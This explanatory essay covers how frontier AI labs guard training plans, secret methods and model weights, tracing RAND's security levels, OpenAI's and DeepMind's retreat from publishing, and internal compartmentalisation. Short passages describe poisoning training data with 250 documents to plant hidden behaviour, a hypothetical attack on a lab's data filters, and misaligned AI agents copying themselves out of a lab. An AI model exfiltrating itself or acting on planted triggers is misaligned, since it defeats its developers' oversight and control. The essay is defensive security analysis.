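# Secrecy, security and investment decisions in frontier AI labs before major training runs

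## What does a lab have to protect before a large training run?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They make a new model in a training run, a continuous computation that often lasts months and uses thousands of specialised chips to adjust the model as it learns from a very large body of data. The run produces a set of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model.

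Training runs have become expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of 78 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. In a public interview in March 2025, CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive recalled studying models that cost 1,000 or 10,000 dollars to train and said the industry was approaching runs of a billion dollars and more. By October 2026, Anthropic had committed to buying roughly 800 billion dollars of computing power, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock-market filing.

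### What exists at each stage

Before a large training run, staff decide how large the model will be, how much data it will see, and how many chips the job will use and for how long, and managers set a budget. A rival who reads those plans learns roughly when the next model will arrive and how much the lab is investing in it.

Next, or at the same time, researchers train models at a fraction of the full size to compare designs. They fit the results to a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's performance from the computing power used to train it. A larger trial, the de-risking run, is meant to find problems before the lab pays for the full run. The results would show a competitor what works and what fails, and finding out what fails can cost just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 5.6 million dollars of computing cost for the final run of its V3 model, excluding earlier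 research and trial experiments. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that analysts put the company's hardware spending at well over 500 million dollars. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the chips were also used for other work, but the gap suggests that much of the spending can fall outside the final run.

Meanwhile engineers write the training code and prepare the data. The raw data is often not very secret, because labs scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. Labs have more need to protect how they select and filter these sources, and the proportions in which they mix them.

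Pretraining starts only then. It is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text and other data and its weights are formed. Post-training follows, with further rounds that make the raw model useful, for instance by rewarding the answers people prefer. It has its own secrets, which cost little to apply. The model then goes into internal deployment, where the lab's own staff and systems use it, and in most cases the lab later releases it to the public.

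Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods, settings and data recipes that make training cheaper or models better. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND prefer the term "algorithmic insights". They can only give older examples that researchers have since published, such as the 2022 "Chinchilla" result, which showed that a lab with a fixed amount of computing power often did better by training a smaller model on more data. That finding can be stated in one sentence, and it changed how labs divide their budgets.

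### Why protection has to come first

On the day before a run starts, the new model's weights do not exist, so nobody can steal them. What a thief can take is everything that tells him how to make them: the plans, the code, the data recipe, the experimental results. (The lab also still holds the weights of its earlier models, which need guarding in any case.)

Within weeks of starting a run, a lab has a valuable partly trained model to protect. Engineers save copies of it at intervals so that a hardware fault does not destroy the work, and each copy is worth more than the last. Performance improves more slowly as training goes on, so a copy from late in pretraining is already close to the finished product, and a thief with enough chips could finish training it. RAND lists model training as one of five environments in which weights need protection, along with research, internal deployment,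 public access over the internet and installation at a customer's site.

A lab cannot build that protection while the run is under way. RAND's researchers judged in 2024 that most of their urgent recommendations, such as gathering all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, would take about a year if a lab gave them priority. They suggested that defences against the most capable states would take perhaps five years. Because a run lasts months, a lab that waits until it has weights worth stealing will probably finish training the model before its defences are ready.

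The risk of tampering is another reason to start early. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe how an attacker can plant text in public sources that a lab will later collect, so that the model learns a hidden behaviour. They cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to do this to models of up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), which are small by frontier standards. In a hypothetical scenario they present, foreign agents first break into a lab to learn how its data filters work, then flood public code collections with material that will pass. A thief could therefore also use a lab's data recipe to work out how to spoil its next run.

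### What a secret is worth

In the same 2025 interview, Amodei spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He gave no examples, and he was asking for government help against industrial espionage at the time, but simple arithmetic shows the figure is not outlandish.

Suppose a training run costs 1 billion dollars without a method that one lab has found, and the method halves the computing power needed for the same result. A rival that got the method would save 500 million dollars, so the secret is worth about that much to the rival. In general, if a run costs *C* and a method divides the computing power needed by *k*, the saving is *C* × (1 − 1/*k*). Even a method that cuts the cost of a billion-dollar run by a tenth would save 100 million dollars, which matches Amodei's figure.

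A stolen method saves a rival money only if the rival has the chips, data and engineers to attempt such a run, although a thief might sell the method to someone better equipped. The method's value also falls over time. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, according to the estimate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use. (Amodei's figure, a fourfold fall in cost each year, implies six months.) A rival who kept pace with the field would therefore reach the same efficiency in about eight months without stealing anything, so the thief gains only that time. However, a good method also works on later runs, when more money is at stake.

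Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, with no research to do, but only that model. A thief who steals a training method must still train a model before having anything to run, but can use the method to build every later model better. Weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them.

Model weights and secret methods differ most in size. The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry one terabyte out of a building in about 13 minutes, but if the lab limits the line to one megabit per second, the same theft takes three months, which gives the lab time to notice. A 500-byte piece of code passes through the slower line in four thousandths of a second. An employee could also memorize it, and participants in RAND's 2025 workshop remarked that some of the most important ideas in the field could have leaked through an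 overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Some secrets are much larger, and a full training system may need tens of thousands of lines of code, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between a method's value and how easy it is to guard.

Because model weights are large files, a lab can protect them by keeping few copies, storing them on a few machines, and monitoring the data that leaves those machines. These measures don't work for a short idea that dozens of people use every day, so the main defence is to limit how many people know all of it.

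### Secrecy and security

Secrecy is about who knows something, while security is about who can get in and what they can take or alter once inside. The two are easy to confuse because labs use them together, but either can exist without the other.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a company with encrypted messages, logged access and strong login checks, where any employee can nevertheless open any research file. That company has decent security but hardly any internal secrecy, so one stolen password exposes all its research files. A lab can also have tight secrecy and poor security, as when only five people know a training recipe but one of them keeps it on an unprotected laptop. Specialists divide information security into confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the material), integrity (nobody has altered it) and availability (it works when needed), and secrecy mainly serves confidentiality.

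Research on confidentiality has concentrated on model weights. RAND chose weights for its 2024 study partly because they are easier to protect than algorithmic secrets. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, judged that security for algorithmic secrets was probably more neglected than security for weights. RAND's 2026 study of methods partly fills this gap.

### The attackers and RAND's five levels

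Rivals want to save money and time, criminals want something to sell or hold to ransom, and states want military and economic advantage. Insiders, people with legitimate access who steal, leak or sabotage, may act for any of these reasons or out of grievance. RAND sorts attackers by resources instead of motives and defines a security level for defending against each class, from SL1 to SL5. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The 2024 report defines the levels for model weights, and the 2026 report keeps the same five classes and adds measures for secret methods.

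| Level | What it should withstand | Typical measures for weights | Typical additions for secret methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: one person, several days, up to 1,000 dollars | Multifactor login, access logs | Monitoring software on key devices |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists: one skilled person, several weeks, up to 10,000 dollars | Storage on servers only, never on laptops; outside security reviews | Need-to-know sharing, exit procedures for leavers |
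| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders: ten professionals, several months, up to 1 million dollars | Access only through software that hinders copying; an insider-threat programme | Codenamed compartments, no personal devices for research |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state services: 100 specialists, a year, up to 10 million dollars | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | Separate encryption for each compartment, strict travel rules |
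| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states: 1,000 specialists, several years, up to 1 billion dollars | Storage on a completely isolated network | No remote work, no one in two top compartments at once |

The budgets describe outside teams, whereas an insider has far less money and far more access. RAND places insiders at SL3 because defending against them takes a comparable effort. A lab at SL2 may therefore be well defended against outsiders but still exposed to its own staff. The table has no separate row for rivals. Hired spies fall under SL3, but a competitor may also recruit someone who knows the method. The experts RAND consulted rated former employees as a feasible route even for the weakest class of attacker.

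SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much the attacker cares about the target. The most capable states can mount more than 100 SL4-sized operations a year, while SL5 covers the few they prioritise most. RAND describes an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop such an attack, and in 2024 considered it out of reach for anyone. A group called the SL5 Task Force has since been working to turn SL5 into a standard that companies could adopt, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, an online survey of the field. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, offered a personal guess that most labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

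The scale is based on expert judgement, not on counts of attacks that succeeded or failed. RAND interviewed 32 specialists for the first report, 14 of them from frontier companies, and drew on 20 participants for the second. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND leaves it to the lab and to policymakers to decide which level a given model or method should have.

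### Two forms of model risk

So far the loss has been mostly commercial, with a rival saving money and a lab losing its lead. Model risk is the harm that a model itself could cause, and it takes two forms.

One risk is that people will use a model to do damage, for example to help make a biological weapon, either through the lab's own service or after stealing the weights. Theft makes this worse because the thief can run the model without the lab's restrictions or monitoring, and for very little money compared with the cost of training it. In 2024, RAND estimated the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

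The other danger is that the model acts against its developers' intentions. Barnett and Scher work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development. They call the extreme case loss of control and expect it to end in human extinction. Amodei is much more optimistic, but in 2025 he also named both human misuse and systems that people may have difficulty controlling as dangers. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's stock-market filing warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Mowshowitz found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger.

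Strong security around the weights directly protects against misuse after theft. It can also help against a model that tries to copy itself out of the lab, and Banerjee and Aarne include misaligned AI agents among the attackers a lab should plan for, along with states, insiders and terrorists. Keeping a training method secret does nothing to make the lab's own model behave well. At most it limits who else can build a similar one, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it highly contested whether that benefits society. There is much less doubt that a leak would hurt the lab's business, so even a lab that cared only about its business would have good reason to hide its methods and lock up its weights.

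## When and why did the labs stop publishing how their models are made?

Until 2020, OpenAI published the size of its language models and a good deal about their training data. In March 2023, it released GPT-4 without disclosing its size and with almost nothing about its data. Google DeepMind kept publishing for longer, but in 2025 some of its scientists told a newspaper about strict new limits on publishing. Leaders of both companies had already argued about openness in January 2016, in private emails that became public only years later, after a lawsuit.

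People may explain secrecy differently to colleagues, customers and courts, so it matters when and to whom they gave their reasons. An email written at the time is usually better evidence of what its author thought than an interview at a product launch. But the public emails from OpenAI's early years are a selection, and one side in the lawsuit made some of them public only because it thought they would help its case.

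### The founders' emails

A small group including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. In their announcement, they promised to "freely collaborate" with others in the field (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*). Musk has since said he chose the word "Open" because the organisation was meant to be open source (Mollman, 2023, *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name*). Open-sourcing an AI system means publishing its code, and often its weights, so that anyone can use and change it.

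OpenAI's founders saw Google as a competitor from the beginning. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI lab, in 2014. In May 2015 Altman wrote privately to Musk that humanity could almost certainly not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email is in the online compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

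On 2 January 2016 DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, emailed Musk to object to interviews in which Musk, Altman and others had praised open source. He wrote that open source was no "panacea" for the safety problem and that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous". He also linked to a December 2015 blog post, "Should AI Be Open?". The exchange is a document from the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It appears in full in *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), an issue of Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that collects company emails from public records.

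Musk forwarded the email, and Sutskever replied with a summary of the blog post's argument. The argument concerns a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system becomes vastly more capable in a very short time. If this can happen, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then a lab that open-sources everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe AI.

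Sutskever largely accepted the conclusion, but thought it applied later. As AI came closer, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" less than an hour after Hassabis's email, with Altman and another founder, Greg Brockman, copied in.

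Within a month of publicly promising openness, OpenAI's founders privately expected to give it up. Sutskever thought secrecy would later be needed for safety, but that openness would help with hiring for now. Many researchers want to publish their work, and a new lab trying to hire them away from Google had to let them. Nobody in the founders' private exchange gives commercial competition as a reason for secrecy, but OpenAI had nothing to sell yet, so this is weak evidence that competition didn't matter to them. They also don't discuss hiding the plans for any particular training run.

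OpenAI published Sutskever's email on 5 March 2024. Musk had just sued the company, complaining that it had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of its main investor, Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). The email helped OpenAI argue that Musk had agreed to less openness all along. In the main text of its post, OpenAI (2024) ended the quotation just before the remark about recruitment, which would have made the early openness look like a hiring tactic.

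A jury rejected Musk's $150 billion claim in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a business, so the verdict doesn't settle why the company stopped publishing.

### From the Charter to GPT-3

In its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, OpenAI first told the public to expect less openness. It said it then published most of its AI research, but that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It expected to share more of its research on safety, policy and standards.

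The Charter's explanation is close to the one Sutskever had given privately two years earlier, but it leaves out recruitment. The clause doesn't mention commercial rivals, though by then OpenAI had a commercial reason to be careful. According to its own 2024 account, its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing power, and by the end of that year they had decided to create a for-profit company. Investors providing that much money presumably want something that competitors can't copy from a published paper.

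OpenAI put the Charter's clause into practice with the staged release of GPT-2. In February 2019 it announced the 1.5-billion-parameter language model but released only a much smaller version, citing the Charter and the risk that people might use the full model to produce deceptive text in bulk. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse.

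The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that the decision threatened the culture of open publication in AI. It argued that private labs already have reasons to keep data and code to themselves, and that a shared expectation of openness is one of the few pressures on them to share. Some critics also suspected a publicity stunt, because calling a model too dangerous to release attracts attention.

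In 2019, OpenAI mainly withheld the finished GPT-2 model. It published the model's size and design, and explained that it had collected the training data from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. Outsiders used that description to build their own version of the dataset, called OpenWebText, as Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic AI mentions in *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (Schmidt, 2023). A well-equipped group could therefore have built something like GPT-2. Delaying the model's release gave people some time to prepare for misuse but did little to stop a competitor.

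Evidence of a more general secrecy comes from an article about OpenAI that Karen Hao published in MIT Technology Review in February 2020. She spent three days at the company's office and conducted nearly three dozen interviews with current and former staff, collaborators and other experts. She found a company "obsessed with maintaining secrecy", as quoted in Slashdot's *The Messy, Secretive Reality Behind OpenAI's Bid To Save the World*. Hao blamed fierce competitiveness and the growing need for money. Microsoft had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI the previous July. Many of her sources insisted on anonymity because they feared retaliation or had no permission to speak. Some AI researchers thought the article's tone was harsher than its findings, but the claim about secrecy fits what OpenAI did next.

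According to SuperSummary's study guide to Hao's 2025 book, *Empire of AI*, Hao describes Altman as increasingly worried about corporate espionage after he joined OpenAI full-time in March 2019, and says he made company data less accessible. In the guide's account, he also argued that the models were becoming advanced enough to be dangerous, so "it was time to restrict research publications and model deployments". This is a summary of a book recalling events from about five years earlier, so its wording deserves less weight than the 2016 emails. If the summary is accurate, Altman was worried about spies and dangerous models at the same time, and greater secrecy addressed both concerns.

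OpenAI's decision to sell access to its next model, GPT-3, complicates the safety explanation. According to SuperSummary, sales began in June 2020 although OpenAI's own safety team thought the product particularly dangerous because the model was good at writing computer code. Customers sent text to OpenAI's servers and received the model's answer, while OpenAI kept the weights. Such a service lets a company watch for misuse and cut off customers, but it also lets the company charge for every use and keep competitors from getting a copy.

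OpenAI still published a long paper about GPT-3. It gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and listed the collections of text used for training, with their proportions. But two collections called "Books1" and "Books2" made up 16 per cent of the data, and outsiders could only guess which books they contained, as Schmidt told Gizmodo for *GPT-4 Is a Giant Black Box*.

OpenAI's leaders were meanwhile still comparing themselves with DeepMind, their old rival. In an October 2020 message listed by Internal Tech Emails, Altman wrote that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind" without many billions of dollars.

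### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023). The 98-page report gives many test results, from a simulated bar exam to three levels of sommelier exam, but describes how OpenAI made the model in only part of one paragraph. That description also fit many other models. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the general design behind nearly all large language models. OpenAI pretrained it on public data and data it had licensed, then adjusted it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of post-training that rewards the answers people prefer.

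OpenAI then listed what it was leaving out: the architecture (including the model's size), the hardware, the amount of computing power, how the dataset was built, the training method, "or similar", a phrase that could cover practically anything. With the missing facts, a competitor could have estimated what the training run had cost and started planning one like it.

| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
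|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion | Withheld |
| Training data | Selection method described | Collections and proportions listed, two of them unexplained | "Publicly available" and licensed data |
| Weights | Released in stages over nine months | Withheld, with access through a paid service | Withheld, with access through a paid service |

OpenAI also left the amount of computing power used to train GPT-4 out of its graphs. It reported that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, and it plotted their results against computing power on an axis scaled so that GPT-4's own equals 1. The graphs therefore show only relative amounts, with the smallest models using less than a ten-thousandth as much as GPT-4. The report also gives the general form of the scaling law without the fitted numbers, which a rival could have used to plan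 its own training runs.

OpenAI did disclose a few facts about the data, because the test scores would have been misleading without them. It had included some practice problems from a set of school mathematics questions in the pretraining data. Parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, had got in by accident, so OpenAI left out the BIG-bench results.

Outsiders had to guess the rest. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense*, a survey written the same month, complains that the report "lacks almost all of the details" needed to understand the design. The survey used published scaling laws to calculate that a model of one supposed size would have needed about 28 trillion tokens of training text, when the largest dataset anyone had reported contained 1.4 trillion. This made that size look doubtful, but the real size could not be worked out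 this way.

OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding details of how it made GPT-4, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4", but did not say how much each mattered. It planned to share further technical details with additional third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company was secretive primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment" and it did not want commercial rivals to replicate its work quickly (Kahn, 2023, *OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*). He said safety would become a reason in the future, once models had capabilities that "could be easily very harmful".

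He also put competition first when he spoke to The Verge. GPT-4 had taken "pretty much all of OpenAI working together for a very long time", he said, and many companies wanted to do the same thing. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change as the models became more powerful.

Sutskever's statements are credible because he made them publicly at the time, knew the decision from the inside, and did not flatter OpenAI. The company had presented itself for years as putting humanity before profit, so he could easily have told reporters that safety came first. He said the opposite in two separate interviews. However, he was speaking about GPT-4, and his ranking does not show how OpenAI's leaders weighed the two reasons when deciding what to publish about later models.

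When Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach, Sutskever said, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He explained that it made no sense to open-source artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human work) if it was going to be extremely powerful. The 2016 email, which OpenAI released a year after the interview, shows that Sutskever had expected from the start that OpenAI would become less open. That makes it harder to believe he had changed his mind, as readers in 2023 could reasonably have thought, though he may have meant that OpenAI should have closed earlier. On the evidence of the email, the belief that powerful AI should not be open was not new in 2023, but OpenAI now had a valuable product and many competitors.

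### Was there a legal reason too?

Several observers suspected that OpenAI also kept its training data secret to protect itself from copyright lawsuits, though it had not said so. Schmidt found it "hard to believe that competition and safety are the only reasons". Much of the text that labs collect from the web is under copyright. People who want to sue over the use of their work must first find out that a lab has used it, which is harder when the dataset is secret. By March 2023 artists and the photo agency Getty Images were suing companies that made image generators, and OpenAI was fighting a proposed class action over GitHub's programming assistant Copilot.

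Vincent asked Sutskever about the suspicion. Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. Vincent then asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data contained no pirated material, and Sutskever did not reply.

His silence proves little, since a company's lawyers would advise against answering such a question whatever the truth was. Fear of lawsuits would also explain why OpenAI hid its list of books but not why it hid how many chips it used, while competition explains everything it withheld. The legal motive was probably real, but OpenAI would have had enough reason to withhold the data without it.

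### Did the other labs follow?

In early 2023 OpenAI was unusually secretive. Schmidt told Gizmodo that DeepMind and Meta had disclosed more about the size, origin and processing of their training data in their papers on two competing models, Gopher and LLaMA, although neither company had released the full dataset. He hoped others would not follow OpenAI. William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, accepted that OpenAI had every right to its decision as a business but called it a "bad precedent". Google took a similar course in May 2023, when it withheld the model's size and the details of its architecture from its technical report on PaLM 2.

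Sutskever had predicted that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that open-sourcing AI was unwise. Less than two years later, Sam Altman, his former chief executive, disagreed. In January 2025, DeepSeek had just shaken the industry with a cheap and capable model whose weights anyone could download. In a public question session on Reddit that month, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, as Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports, and he favoured publishing more research. He added that not everyone at OpenAI shared his view and that greater openness was not the company's highest priority.

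That August OpenAI released two models with downloadable weights, but not the data it had trained them on. Weights alone don't show how to make the next model, so a lab can become more open by releasing them and still keep its most valuable methods secret.

Competition made OpenAI more closed in 2023 and made Altman want to be more open in 2025. A lab that is ahead gains by hiding its methods, but it may lose developers and goodwill by staying closed if a rival is giving away models that are nearly as good. Altman's remark suggests that OpenAI's position on openness depended at least partly on what its competitors were doing, not only on how dangerous its models had become.

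### Google DeepMind

Hassabis's 2016 email warning against open-sourcing AI is direct evidence that he had safety objections to it before OpenAI had released anything important. Yet his own lab published a great deal in the following years. More than two million researchers in 190 countries have used its best-known result, the protein-structure system AlphaFold2, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won a Nobel Prize for the system. His warning and the lab's publishing are compatible, because a lab can publish the science behind a tool for biologists and still think it reckless to publish instructions for building general intelligence.

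The later restrictions are known from anonymous accounts. On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the lab had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for research papers. The sources said the changes were meant to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now needed several approvals before they could publish, and certain papers had to wait six months, according to Investing.com's summary, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that the embargo applied to work the company considered strategic.

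A six-month embargo is long enough to matter commercially. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, the rate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use, a method that halves the requirement puts a lab about eight months ahead of the field. After six months, a competitor would gain only about two months by reading the paper. The lab gives up little by publishing then, and its researchers still get the credit, which helps with the recruitment problem Sutskever identified in 2016.

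Google had learned that publishing research promptly could help its competitors. Its researchers published the Transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI built the GPT models on it. According to Xataka On, a current DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that it was hard to imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper today.

Some of the papers that DeepMind reportedly held back contained no valuable method. Sherwood News mentions work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A competitor could not have used the first kind to build anything, so DeepMind most likely withheld it to avoid embarrassment. It might have delayed the second kind to give OpenAI time to fix the flaws, or to avoid a public quarrel, but the accounts by former researchers don't show which.

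## Who inside a lab is allowed to know about the next model?

Even if a lab stops publishing its methods, its own staff may still be able to read them, and staff change jobs, talk to friends and occasionally sell what they know. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore also limit which employees can learn about a sensitive project or method. Security specialists call this compartmentalisation, and OpenAI reportedly calls it "tenting".

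Most of what is known about tenting comes from a July 2025 Financial Times article based on unnamed sources, which other outlets then summarised. Anthropic's chief executive briefly described his company's rules in 2023, when the company was far smaller. Either lab may have changed its rules since.

### How a compartment works

Intelligence services used compartments long before AI labs existed. Someone in charge decides a project is sensitive and gives it a code name that doesn't hint at its content. Staff can then use the name on calendars, budgets and requests for computing time without explaining the work to everyone who sees them.

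The project's leaders draw up a list of people who may know about it. They usually decide by "need to know", so even a senior or trusted employee stays off the list unless their job requires the information. When someone is added, a person already on the list "reads them in" by explaining the work and the rules for discussing it. People on the list share message channels, folders and code that other staff can't open.

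Rules also limit where members may talk and to whom. These are the hardest to enforce, because software can't control spoken conversations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways a secret method could leak. The experts they consulted rated exploiting human weaknesses as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states.

The list of people allowed to know about the next model can reveal information whether or not other staff can read it. If they can, they may guess what the project is about from the specialists on the list. If the list is hidden, a member who wants to discuss the work has to ask whether a colleague is on it, and asking reveals that the project exists.

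### The Strawberry tent

In 2024 OpenAI was developing o1, code-named Strawberry, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), OpenAI kept code, data and even conversations separate between teams, and only people cleared for the project had access.

The summaries of the Financial Times article differ slightly on who could discuss Strawberry. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in communal office spaces. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that only colleagues with access could discuss it with the people working on it. The two rules would have had much the same effect in practice, since a Strawberry researcher had to know that the person at the next desk also had access before asking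 them for advice on the project.

One insider complained that with OpenAI's Strawberry project, "you either had everything or nothing". An engineer who could help with one part had to learn about all of it or stay out, so OpenAI had to either reveal far more than the task required or go without the help. The same person said that OpenAI later let people learn about the things they needed "without being read in on others".

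OpenAI was already using tenting for Strawberry in 2024, so the practice did not begin as a response to DeepSeek's release of a rival reasoning model in January 2025, as some coverage suggests. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* gives a more plausible account, in which OpenAI had been tightening security since 2024 and moved faster after DeepSeek's release. OpenAI said it was not reacting to any particular incident.

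Tenting protects against spies, leakers and departing staff, but it would not have stopped the distillation that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. A rival can do this by putting questions to the finished model, without knowing how OpenAI built it.

### How tight was it really?

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices described a much more open company in a Reuters report (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). They said that anyone with access to the company's main codebase could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict access controls, and one of the five agreed that the company had restricted access to such work.

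Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI may have restricted access to Strawberry and a few other projects while leaving most of its research open to any curious engineer. But forbidding project members to mention a method at lunch achieves little if a colleague outside the project can read it in the code.

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who joined OpenAI in May 2024 and left in mid-2025, described working there in *Reflections on OpenAI*, an essay on his website, calv.info. He called the company "a very secretive place" and wrote that he couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on. Nearly all communication took place on the messaging service Slack, in "a handful of slack workspaces with various permissions". With so few workspaces for 3,000 people, OpenAI seems to have had a few broad layers of access rather than separate access controls for each project. However, French-Owen worked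 on Codex, a programming product, so he may have seen little of how OpenAI protected its training research.

French-Owen attributed the secrecy to publicity. He regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before the company announced it internally, and some outsiders ran automated programs to look for signs of upcoming features. He also wrote that OpenAI guarded its revenue and spending figures more closely. Nobody could build a model from those figures, so at least some of the internal secrecy protected the business rather than the technology.

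OpenAI enforces its rules. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that by 1 October 2026 the company had parted ways with three researchers who, in its words, "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

### Anthropic's need-to-know rule

Dario Amodei said in a 2023 podcast interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, that Anthropic had recently begun to tell staff about each "compute multiplier" only if they needed to know. Anthropic gives this name to design improvements that make training more efficient, because having one is equivalent to having more computing power.

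As a result, Amodei said, very few people could leak all of the multipliers, and a larger number could leak one. He compared this to how intelligence agencies and resistance cells operate. He urged other companies to do the same, although he acknowledged that Anthropic benefited, in a narrow sense, when competitors' designs leaked.

Anthropic's compartments, as he described them, each cover a single method, while the original Strawberry tent covered a whole project. These narrower compartments avoid the "everything or nothing" problem, at least where the code allows it. An engineer can run an efficient training routine and use its output without seeing how it works, but it is harder for a researcher to improve the routine without that knowledge.

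Google DeepMind's restrictions on research papers control what leaves the company. They don't indicate how much one DeepMind team may know about another's work.

### One trusted core or many compartments?

Amodei told Patel that if everyone in a company of 1,000 people knew every secret, he could guarantee that there would be both a leaker and a spy among them. Even if each employee had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* people leaked that year would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63 per cent for 1,000 people and 95 per cent for 3,000.

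A lab can reduce the number of people who know each secret by sharing all its secrets with a small trusted core or by giving each secret to a different group. The table compares these choices for a lab with 1,000 employees and ten secret methods, assuming that a leaker reveals everything they know. The leak rate is invented, so only the comparison matters.

| Who knows the ten methods | Chance of losing at least one | Chance of losing all ten | Average number lost per year |
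|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 employees know all ten | 63% | 63% | 6.3 |
| A core of 30 people knows all ten | 3% | 3% | 0.3 |
| Ten separate groups of 30 know one each | 26% | Almost zero | 0.3 |

Both restricted arrangements lose far less than the open one, and on average they lose the same amount. The core will probably go decades without a leak, but then a single leak would reveal everything. The compartments leak more often, but each leak reveals only one method.

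Compartments let 300 people work on the secret methods instead of 30, without increasing the average loss from leaks. They also make each person a less attractive target, since a rival who bribes or hires a member of one group gets only a tenth of what a core member could provide.

The argument for a core is that the methods have to work together. Two changes may each improve a small model but interfere with each other in a large one, and people who know about only one of them can't anticipate this. Somebody also has to assemble the full training run. French-Owen observed that the best research managers "connect the dots" between many separate efforts and combine them into a larger training run. They couldn't do this if they only had access to one compartment. A core of 30 people is also much easier to screen and watch than 300 people in ten groups.

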